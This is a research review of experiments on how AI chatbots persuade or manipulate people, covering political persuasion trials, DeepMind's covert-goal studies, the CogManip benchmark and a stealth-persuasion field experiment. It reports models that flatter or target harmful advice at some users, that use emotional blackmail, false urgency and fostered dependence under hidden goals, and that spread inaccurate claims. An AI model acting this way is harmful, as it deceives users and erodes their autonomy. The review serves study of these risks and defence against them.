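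When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it actually produced the reply, so this apparent planning may not be real. The experiment also had no real users, and the largest model had 27 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading models have. The experiment shows how targeting can arise, but not whether it has arisen in a commercial chatbot.

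The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a milder version of the problem, and people noticed it within days because it affected users in general. If a model encouraged only one user in fifty, most people would have nothing to report, and those affected might be the least likely to complain.

Later evidence suggests that real ratings can create the same incentive. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that users rated some potentially harmful conversations more highly than ordinary helpful ones. Those conversations could move people towards false beliefs or actions at odds with their own values. A company could keep its promise not to optimise for time spent and still train on such ratings, because a thumbs-up records how satisfied someone felt, not how long they stayed.

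## How far a chatbot told to persuade can change beliefs and actions

Training on users' ratings can teach a model to influence people even if no one tells it to. In most persuasion studies, researchers instead tell a chatbot which opinion to argue for, have it talk to paid participants, and measure how much their opinions change. The results give a rough idea of how much influence an operator could gain by adding a paragraph to a system prompt. Most of the studies are about politics, where researchers can compare chatbots with adverts and canvassers.

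### How the experiments work

A participant first rates how much she agrees with a statement, such as "The government should cap rent increases", from 0 to 100. Software then assigns her at random either to a chatbot with instructions to win her over or to a control group, which typically chats with a bot about something neutral. Several minutes later she rates the statement again, and the researchers compare the two groups:

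effect = average final rating in the persuasion group − average final rating in the control group

Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, and the persuasion group ends at 62 while the control group ends at 52. The effect is 10 points, not 12, because people apparently rise by 2 points without persuasion.

An average effect of 10 points can mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. It doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides, so some researchers also count how many people cross the midpoint of the scale.

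### Voters in three national elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot could change voters' candidate preferences during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned participants to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, they report larger shifts in preference than researchers usually find for video adverts. According to a summary of the paper, the conversations lasted three to five rounds, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. The team ran a fourth experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs.

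The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so a chatbot can evidently have an effect even when people know its aim. The effect might have been larger on people who did not know.

The chatbots relied mainly on factual claims and evidence, but some of the claims were false. In their accompanying commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that the models spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when told to be truthful. If a model can draw on more good arguments for one candidate than for the other, voters on the two sides will hear different amounts of false information.

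### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, provides the most detailed evidence on why these conversations work. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average.

Chatting with a model shifted people's views more than reading a 200-word message it had written, by about 3 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5.

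The researchers also gave the models different strategies. Models told to present facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two well-known techniques did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences and listens without judging.

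The successful strategies all used many checkable claims. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

Developers can also train a model to persuade. In one study, researchers used more than 56,000 conversations to build a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This increased the open models' persuasive effect by 2.3 points. The effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with a modest budget could therefore build a persuasive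 chatbot without the consent of any large AI company.

Ordinary post-training can matter more than the computing power used to train a model. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, although the researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed between them. They estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points.

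Personal information made little difference to how persuasive the models were. Some models received participants' starting opinions and their reasons for them, and others were trained on data that also included participants' age, party and other details. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, which conflicts with the larger UK experiments.

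Tailoring arguments to the user may matter more in private life than in politics. The arguments about a tax are much the same for everyone, but a chatbot that remembers a user's divorce can pick the arguments about her new boyfriend that would worry her most.

### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims, using another model whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. That model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the more persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

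The researchers found no evidence that lies persuade better than the truth. When they told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, since a model that has to produce 25 of them in nine minutes may run out of good ones.

The researchers also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would have an effect of about 16 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

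### Comparisons with adverts and expert persuaders

A shift of 10 points is easier to judge alongside the effect of campaign-style videos, which Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared with chatbots in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They ran two experiments with 19,145 Americans and seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and counted how many people took the chatbot's side at the end.

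In the first experiment, chatbots argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. They raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of 30 to 60 seconds. Chatbots that argued against a $15 minimum wage raised opposition by 13.6 points. The researchers used an earlier study to estimate the effect of a video on that issue at 5.9 points, because a technical fault had left their own video blank.

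Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, though Grok still did better than the videos. None of the chatbots in the first experiment refused to argue its assigned side.

The comparison somewhat favours the chatbots, because a typical participant got more than 600 words of argument from the chatbot, while the videos lasted at most a minute. It is a fair test of what a campaign could achieve with someone willing to chat, but campaigns can also show a video to millions of people who would not chat with a bot.

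Chen and colleagues also tried the UK experiments' instruction to use facts. It made no difference overall, but it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to under 13. Asking for more facts therefore does not reliably make every model more persuasive.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled persuaders, including winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which issues to argue, had about eight paid hours to research them and could win up to £1,000. Participants talked by text to one of these people or to an AI model, without knowing which.

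The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. The debaters then had two days of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed by about 4 points afterwards.

The AI's speed seems to explain its lead over the coached debaters. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its lead disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

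### From opinions to signatures and donations

People often hold opinions without acting on them, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots can get people to act. The study asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant entered a name and email address and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

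After about seven minutes with a persuasive chatbot, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. In the first experiment, they also gave the organisation about 8 pence more of their bonus.

A chatbot's effect on opinions was practically unrelated to its effect on signatures, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions. Instructions to present facts about the issue were among the best for changing opinions but came last of eight strategies for signatures, at 16.2 points. A combination of all the strategies came first, at 23.7, followed by helping people plan when and how they would act, at 21.2.

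Three other strategies come close to manipulative cues. One stirred up empathy and outrage, another had people imagine regretting their inaction, and a third led them through a series of small commitments. All three worked, but none much better than the planning strategy, so a campaign would gain little by putting emotional pressure on people.

The chatbots changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the increase in signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. Getting someone to act may therefore take less persuasion than changing her opinion, if she was already inclined to act.

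In the study with expert persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered everyone a new £1 and could no longer detect an effect from talking to either the chatbot or the canvassers.

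### How long the changes last

In the first of the large UK experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, close to the one-third that Lin and colleagues found among voters. The longest follow-up was in the study of expert persuaders, where Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared.

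An effect of 1.9 points could still matter in a close election if a chatbot reached enough people. It also suggests that participants had not just been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since few would keep doing that for months. But one political conversation usually has little effect by the following year.

A smaller study suggests the opposite. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong to rate how immoral the acts in a set of short cases were, on a nine-point scale. In one case, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance. Participants then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and the other four with a neutral chatbot.

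The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Among the 26 people it pushed towards strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and to 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8, among the 47 people who came back. Ratings hardly changed in the neutral condition.

Teng and colleagues describe the effects as growing stronger over the two weeks, but the change between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and the team infers from this that participants had not noticed the attempt to influence them. This evidence is indirect, because someone can notice a chatbot's aim and still like the chatbot.

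The design also has a weakness that could produce an apparent lasting effect without any persuasion. Suppose someone would usually rate a case 5.5 but happens to give it a 4 the first time. If the chatbot then argues for strictness, her next rating and the one two weeks later would probably be higher even if it didn't persuade her. Unusually high first ratings would drift down in the same way. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The neutral condition may not reveal it, because its average combines high and low first ratings, whose drifts would cancel out.

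The team reports that additional analyses ruled this explanation out, but randomly assigning the direction of each argument would have been a better safeguard. The evidence for lasting changes in people's morals is still weak, because the study had so few participants and larger studies find that effects fade.

### DeepMind's test of manipulative cues

None of these experiments was designed to distinguish manipulation from honest argument. At Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues tried to do so in nine studies using Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the United States, the UK and India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health.

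In the policy studies, participants gave their views on a proposal such as letting police use live facial recognition in public. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to cause side effects. The researchers had invented the funds and supplements, so participants had no outside knowledge of them.

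About a third of the participants talked to a version of Gemini that had a covert goal and was told to use manipulative cues. Another third talked to a version that had the covert goal but no instructions to use such cues, and was told not to deceive anyone or invent information. The rest had no chatbot and turned over cards with arguments that favoured one side.

The team counted a belief as "strengthened" if someone who was neutral or already leaned toward the chatbot's position moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. A belief "flipped" if someone who leaned against it crossed the midpoint. The table gives the share of eligible participants in each group, calculated from the team's published counts.

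| Change and subject | Covert goal and cues | Covert goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened, policy | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Strengthened, finance | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Strengthened, health | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Flipped, policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Flipped, finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Flipped, health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

In policy and finance, both versions of Gemini changed more minds than the cards did. Some people also acted on their new views. In finance, about 61% of those who had talked to Gemini staked an additional bonus on their chosen investments, compared with 52% of those who had read cards. In policy, those who had talked to Gemini were somewhat more willing to sign a petition (about 40%, compared with 34%), but not reliably more willing to donate.

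On health, by contrast, 300 of the 600 people (50%) who talked to the version with only a covert goal strengthened their view, compared with 315 of the 546 (58%) who read the cards, a statistically significant difference. The version told to use cues reversed more beliefs than the cards did, but neither version made people reliably more willing to spend their bonus on the supplement.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in caution about health kept it close to the information in its instructions. Participants found it repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. The health cards may also have been unusually persuasive, because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group, while the finance cards gave the views of analysts. The cards strengthened 58% of beliefs in health but only 17% in finance, so weak finance cards may partly explain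 why Gemini seemed persuasive on that subject.

### Whether manipulative cues work

The team used another model to look for the eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations. At least one appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only a covert goal. A chatbot given a goal may therefore use some manipulation even if its operator never mentions tactics.

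In the policy conversations, the version told to manipulate used cues more than three times as often as the other version, but did not change significantly more beliefs. The two versions did differ on some measures in finance and health, but the researchers had not counted cues in those conversations.

People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to be persuaded where it maligned others or made users doubt their surroundings. These correlations are weak, and causation may run the other way, since a model may appeal to guilt when it is already failing to persuade.

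Counting cues is also difficult. The judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of borderline cases. Experts did not agree closely with the model or the other raters. Neither 30.3% nor 8.8% is therefore exact, but the gap between them is large enough that a good deal of error would not erase it.

Shen and colleagues likewise found that tests for manipulative language barely predicted how far people's beliefs moved. But the DeepMind team counts manipulative cues as process harm even when they fail to persuade.

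Participants in India also responded differently from those in the United States and the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, they were less likely to strengthen a belief but more likely to commit to an action. Most other persuasion experiments used British or American participants, so their results may not hold elsewhere.

### Testing models on simulated users

Human experiments are slow, and ethics rules limit what researchers can do to participants, so *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model in their place. The researchers wrote 1,000 scenarios, each about a user with particular weaknesses and a dilemma, and had 13 models advise that user for four turns. A hidden instruction gave the adviser its main objective. Another model then scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 tactics, including emotional blackmail, false urgency and sycophancy.

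Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest manipulation scores, each above 30 out of a possible 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite being about as capable, so more capable models are not necessarily more manipulative. Scenarios about emotional support drew the most flattery and encouragement of dependence, but those about life choices, purchases and public issues drew more manipulative tactics overall.

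Yue and colleagues also changed the hidden objective for two of the models. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to steer the user, prolong the chat or encourage dependence, it used more emotional blackmail and fostered more dependence. It did less of both when they told it to be objective and respect the user's autonomy. The same changes barely affected how well the simulated user resisted GPT-5.4. Some models therefore seem easier than others for an operator to turn against users.

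The scores for actual influence are less trustworthy. In CogManip, emotional blackmail was the tactic most closely linked with simulated users giving up their own judgement. In DeepMind's experiments, real people were influenced less when the chatbot appealed to guilt or fear. The tests differ in other ways, but a model playing a vulnerable person may give in to blackmail because characters in stories do, while a real participant may get annoyed.

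### When persuasion becomes manipulation

In most of these experiments, chatbots changed opinions mainly by giving people arguments and claims. When the claims are true and the chatbot's aim is open, this is rational persuasion, however large the effect. A voter who changes her mind about nuclear power after reading ten accurate facts has not been wronged, even if a company wrote the chatbot's instructions.

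False claims matter because they give users wrong information to reason with. In the study of expert persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants were also as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A user who carefully judges a chatbot by its arguments may therefore still be misled.

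A hidden goal can also turn persuasion into manipulation, even if every claim is true. In the petition experiments, the researchers instructed the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone, and told participants only afterwards. Susser and colleagues would probably count this as manipulation, because the aim was hidden. Under other definitions, it would depend on whether the chatbot left out facts in a way likely to distort people's decisions.

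Persuasion by sheer volume is harder to classify. People may weigh each of the AI's 37 claims, or find the one argument in the long list that matters to them, and both would be ordinary reasoning. But they may also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, and then the chatbot would be exploiting a mental shortcut. Hackenburg and colleagues cannot tell these explanations apart. They note that opinions people form without much thought tend to fade faster, and the AI's effects faded no faster than those of the slower human persuaders, which is some evidence that people were thinking.

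### What paid experiments leave unknown

The participants in these experiments were paid to hold a conversation, usually on a subject the researchers had chosen. Many seem to have found it interesting, since in the large UK experiments they could stop after two turns without losing their fee but stayed for seven on average. Even so, people paid to discuss rail policy give it more attention than they would at home, where they could end the chat or change the subject.

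Assigned topics probably also make people easier to persuade, because people usually know far less about a topic like tax exemptions for private schools than about their own marriage. Few participants can have had firm views on all 707 issues, and none had heard of DeepMind's invented supplements. In the study with expert persuaders, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was largest among participants who knew least about the issue.

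The actions were also small. Signing a petition takes a minute and 21 pence is little to give away, while leaving a partner may mean finding somewhere else to live. A chatbot that can get people to sign a petition or donate a few pence may have much less influence over decisions like leaving a partner.

None of these studies tested dating advice, and their results could apply to it in opposite ways. A chatbot can't produce 37 checkable facts about a boyfriend it knows only from one person's messages, so it would lack the material that persuaded people best in politics. It could still make general claims about partners who stay silent, which the user would find hard to check. But the petition experiments suggest that facts matter less when someone is already inclined to act. A woman who asks "Should I end it?" may be close to a decision, and an offer to help her choose the evening and draft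 the message might influence her more than any argument about whether to end it.

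## Why hidden political persuasion had little effect in everyday use

In most persuasion experiments, people have already agreed to discuss a subject with a chatbot. At home, someone may use ChatGPT for months without mentioning politics. But people are familiar with their own chatbot, which may remember them and has many chances to repeat an argument. To test the combined effect of these differences, Velez and colleagues built a chatbot, gave people a month to get used to it, and then secretly instructed it to take political sides.

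### The eight-week experiment

In summer 2026, the researchers emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Their new chatbot worked much like commercial ones, with web search, a voice mode and a phone app. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5. For four weeks the researchers paid participants to use it for tasks such as planning a trip, and average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

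In early August the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. The control group (1,106 people) kept using the same chatbot for eight weeks. The stealth group (1,422 people) got a version with a hidden instruction to argue for universal basic income with people who opposed it and against it with people who supported it. The remaining 632 people used the unmodified chatbot for eight weeks and then, during the final survey, had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. The other two groups chatted about autumn instead.

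The hidden instruction allowed only light persuasion. When a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, the chatbot was supposed to add one or two sentences on basic income "as a natural continuation, not a lecture". It could do this at most once per conversation, and not at all if nothing fitted. For example, someone who asked how to budget after losing a job might get several useful tips, followed by a remark that a guaranteed monthly payment would make periods without work easier to survive.

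Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected a chatbot to be able to persuade people about it. Few Americans have firm views on the subject, politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, and it has some connection with everyday worries about work and bills. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote basic income, as a remedy for jobs lost to their own products.

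### What eight weeks of hidden arguments achieved

The table shows how far people moved towards the side the chatbot argued for, compared with people whose chatbot had not tried to persuade them.

| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in an imaginary vote on $1,500 a month for every adult | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

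If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average person in the stealth group ended up closer to the chatbot's side than about 51% of the comparison group. The figure was about 64% after one open conversation.

The stealth effect is only just distinguishable from zero. It passed the preregistered one-sided test, but its uncertainty range runs from zero to 0.069 SD. The shift of 1 percentage point in the imaginary vote could easily be due to chance. None of the seven weekly surveys showed a detectable effect, and there was no sign that the arguments' effect was building up.

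The tenfold gap exaggerates the open conversation's advantage, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards, while the stealth group might have received the remarks weeks earlier. They had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the stealth effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's 0.36 SD effect would have lasted. If it faded as GPT-4o's effect did in the large UK experiments, it would shrink to 0.13–0.15 SD after a month, about four times the stealth effect.

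### Receiving a message and accepting it

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, offer a simple way to understand the gap. Following the political scientist John Zaller, they divide persuasion into two steps: a person has to receive a message and then accept it. As a formula:

average effect = share of people who receive the message × average change among those who receive it

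Practically all participants in paid experiments receive the persuasive message, but a campaign has to pay to reach voters through adverts, phone calls or canvassers. When Chen and colleagues included this cost, they estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign methods, but that the ordinary methods were much easier to use on a large scale. A company with a popular chatbot doesn't have to pay to reach its users, but they have come to talk about something other than politics.

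In the eight-week experiment, four in ten people in the stealth group never saw basic income mentioned. The chatbot brought it up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. When the researchers saw how slowly the message was spreading, they added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. They estimate that without these changes, it would have taken 11 more weeks to reach as many people.

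Other political subjects would have offered fewer openings than basic income. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. Even when a conversation seemed to offer an opening for basic income, the chatbot took it only 11% of the time. A more forceful instruction would have raised that figure, but also the risk that users would notice the persuasion.

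### Adjusting for people who never saw the argument

If rarity were the whole explanation, the people who did receive the message should have moved about as far as those who had the open conversation. Velez and colleagues checked this by dividing the average effect by the share of people the instruction reached:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The share is 51% rather than 60% because the calculation counts only people to whom the chatbot argued its assigned side, and some of its mentions of basic income did not clearly take that side. The calculation also includes only people who answered the final survey, and it assumes that the instruction had no effect on anyone who never saw such an argument.

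The message was weak as well as rare. A shift of 0.07 SD is only about a fifth of 0.36 SD. If 51% of people had received the message and each had moved by 0.36 SD, the average shift across the whole group would have been 0.18 SD, more than five times what the researchers found.

The hidden persuasion was short. In a typical stealth conversation where basic income came up, the sentences that named it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about budgeting leaves no room for the long exchange of claims and replies that persuaded people in earlier experiments.

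The effect of the remarks may also have faded. Among people whose chats offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the stealth effect was 0.10 SD, or 0.14 SD after adjusting for exposure. Among those who had an opening in the last seven days, it was 0.06 SD, or 0.09 SD after adjustment. This pattern is consistent with fading, but Velez and colleagues warn against reading these figures as cause and effect, because people who happened to discuss money just before the survey may differ from the rest.

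The models could persuade people. In a separate test, a single conversation arguing against people's views on basic income shifted those views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

The effect was also no larger among people expected to give the chatbot more openings for persuasion. The researchers replayed each person's earlier chats to predict how often the subject would come up, then split people into thirds. The top third went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78. This is weak evidence, because the groups differed by only about one conversation and nobody had many. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of conversations, the top third would have moved roughly 0.03 SD further than the bottom third, and the experiment was too small to detect that reliably.

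### What users noticed

People in the stealth group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or keep using it (0.11 SD each). These differences are small and only just statistically significant, and the researchers treat them as exploratory. But it is striking that they appeared at all, since the chatbot averaged barely one persuasive conversation per person in eight weeks.

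Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried hidden political persuasion would risk driving users away. The evidence for that is mixed. The stealth group trusted the chatbot as much as other participants did and sent it about as many messages, but the researchers were paying everyone to keep chatting, so this is weak evidence that ordinary users would stay. Participants also knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information, so they may have been more alert than ordinary users.

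People can notice an attempt at persuasion and still be persuaded. Participants rated the open conversation 1.55 SD higher than the chat about autumn on how much it tried to persuade them, yet it changed their minds far more than the hidden remarks did. Believing that a chatbot is hostile may offer more protection. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive if people had first read a short message calling it biased against their side.

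An operator therefore faces a trade-off. Having its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder would probably change more minds, but more users would notice and some would dislike it. Velez and colleagues used software that predicts users' preferences to compare pairs of replies to the same opening messages, one written under the stealth instruction and one under the open instruction. The software rated the stealth reply higher in 67% of pairs.

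### How far the result reaches

The experiment is good evidence against the fear that a company could shift public opinion on a policy by slipping arguments into conversations about other things. The researchers think the effect would be even smaller on a more divisive issue or in a major election, where people hold firmer views. They also made the chatbot's task easier by paying for conversations and suggesting economic topics.

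But a determined company could go further than the researchers did. Instead of only changing a chatbot's system prompt, it could train the model to be more persuasive, have it draw on slanted sources, or keep trying to persuade users for years as they come to rely on it. If the measured 1-point shift were real and every voter used such a chatbot, even that effect could decide a referendum that would otherwise have finished 50.5% to 49.5%.

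The paper dates from 25 November 2026 and is too recent to have drawn published replies, but two slightly earlier commentaries reach similar conclusions. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them once you have it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for effects in the 2026 midterms and finds little. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

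Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence than the text messages, because adverts aren't conversations with a chatbot and many other things could have affected those races. The text messages show how few people will talk to a campaign's chatbot when nobody pays them.

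None of this easily applies to someone who asks a chatbot for advice. A woman who asks whether to leave her boyfriend has raised the subject herself, so the formula's share of people who receive the message is 100%. She also wants an answer, whereas the people in the stealth group had not asked for an opinion on basic income.

A pilot that Velez and colleagues ran in July comes closer to her situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, to leave out the harms unless the user mentioned them, and to steer web searches towards favourable sources. The other half got a balanced account. The slanted version moved people by 0.17 SD, five times the effect of the hidden remarks on basic income. The difference was 0.10 SD after three weeks and had practically gone after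 nine.

The effect on one belief lasted longer than the effects on the others. Eight weeks after the first survey, people who had used the slanted version still agreed less that scientists consider social media harmful, by about 0.1 SD. The pilot was not preregistered, and participants did not choose the subject, but it suggests that a hidden slant has more effect when the conversation is already about the issue, and that it can leave people with a distorted idea of what experts think.

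People do want recommendations when they shop. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,012 regular e-book readers browsed real Kindle titles and picked one to keep. When the researchers told a chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did so, far more than when the sponsored books simply appeared among the options. The chatbot was also more effective than placement alone when told to hide its intent, and even when readers were warned and saw a "Sponsored" label. Ending up with an unwanted novel does little harm, so people may have had no reason to resist.

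Advice can also change what people do without changing what they believe. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, a study of about 4,000 Americans, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) gave some participants up to five minutes to discuss inflation and their finances with an AI assistant. Most asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended cutting back. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but their understanding of the economics barely changed. The assistant had no hidden aim, but if it had, an opinion survey like the one in the basic-income experiment might have missed its influence.

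Voting lies between a policy argument and a private decision. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that people seldom ask for a voting recommendation, and add that those who raise politics tend to be politically engaged and hard to persuade. That may be true of a Senate race, but Anthropic found that requests for recommendations were more common in obscure contests, about which even people who follow politics closely may have no opinion. A chatbot with a hidden preference would meet little resistance from those voters.

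The stealth chatbot also nearly always argued against people's existing views, whereas one steering the woman to leave her boyfriend would be pushing her in a direction she was already considering. Someone who fears his colleagues are plotting against him may return to the subject every evening for weeks, which is far more exposure than a remark or two about basic income.

To test such steering directly, researchers would have to secretly instruct a chatbot to break up couples or worsen people's fears, which no ethics board should approve.

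## What reduces the risk, from user habits to law

No trial has tested a safeguard against a chatbot secretly instructed to break up couples. The evidence on safeguards comes from milder cases, mostly flattery in short conversations and open political persuasion. Users can take the easiest measures themselves.

### What users can do

A simple habit is to ask a question instead of stating a view. For *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions with no clear answer, such as "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?" They used a language model to turn each question into ten statements, some plain and some beginning "I believe" or "I am convinced". They then gave all 440 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had two models grade the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

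Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. Replies to statements scored about 3.6 points higher, or 24% of the scale, and the more certain the user sounded, the higher the score. Replies about hobbies and relationships were more sycophantic than those about medical or mental-health topics.

Part of this gap may come from the scoring. Someone who asks a neutral question has given the chatbot no view to agree with, so a low sycophancy score doesn't show that the advice was better. The more useful finding is that turning a statement into a question before answering it reduced sycophancy more than telling the chatbot not to be sycophantic. This worked best when a separate model rewrote the statement and passed on only the question.

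Users can rewrite their prompts themselves. In this invented example, the second prompt keeps the facts, drops the user's conclusion and asks for the other person's side.

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| "I'm convinced my boyfriend has gone quiet because he's lost interest. I think I should end it." | "My boyfriend has barely spoken to me for two weeks. What could explain that, how might he describe those two weeks, and what should I find out before deciding whether to end it?" |

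The evidence for asking about the other person's side is indirect. Cheng and colleagues found that agreeing replies mentioned the other person's view less often, but did not test whether asking for it makes people more willing to apologise. The chatbot's account of what the boyfriend thinks would still be a guess, so it is most useful as a list of things to ask him. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that the study used single messages written for the purpose, while real conversations have many turns. The woman may have revealed her own view by her third message.

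Voters can check a chatbot's recommendation by entering the same opinions in a voting advice application. If the results differ, the party positions published in the application show which issues separate the parties. This check is most useful in elections that chatbots have little information about. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones. However, small local elections are also less likely to have a voting advice application.

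Anyone in a crisis should talk to a person, such as a doctor, a friend or a crisis line worker. This advice rests on reasoning rather than trials, because researchers could not ethically assign suicidal people at random to a chatbot or a human. A friend can see that someone hasn't slept, come round and ring a doctor, while a chatbot has only what the user writes.

### Whether warnings protect people

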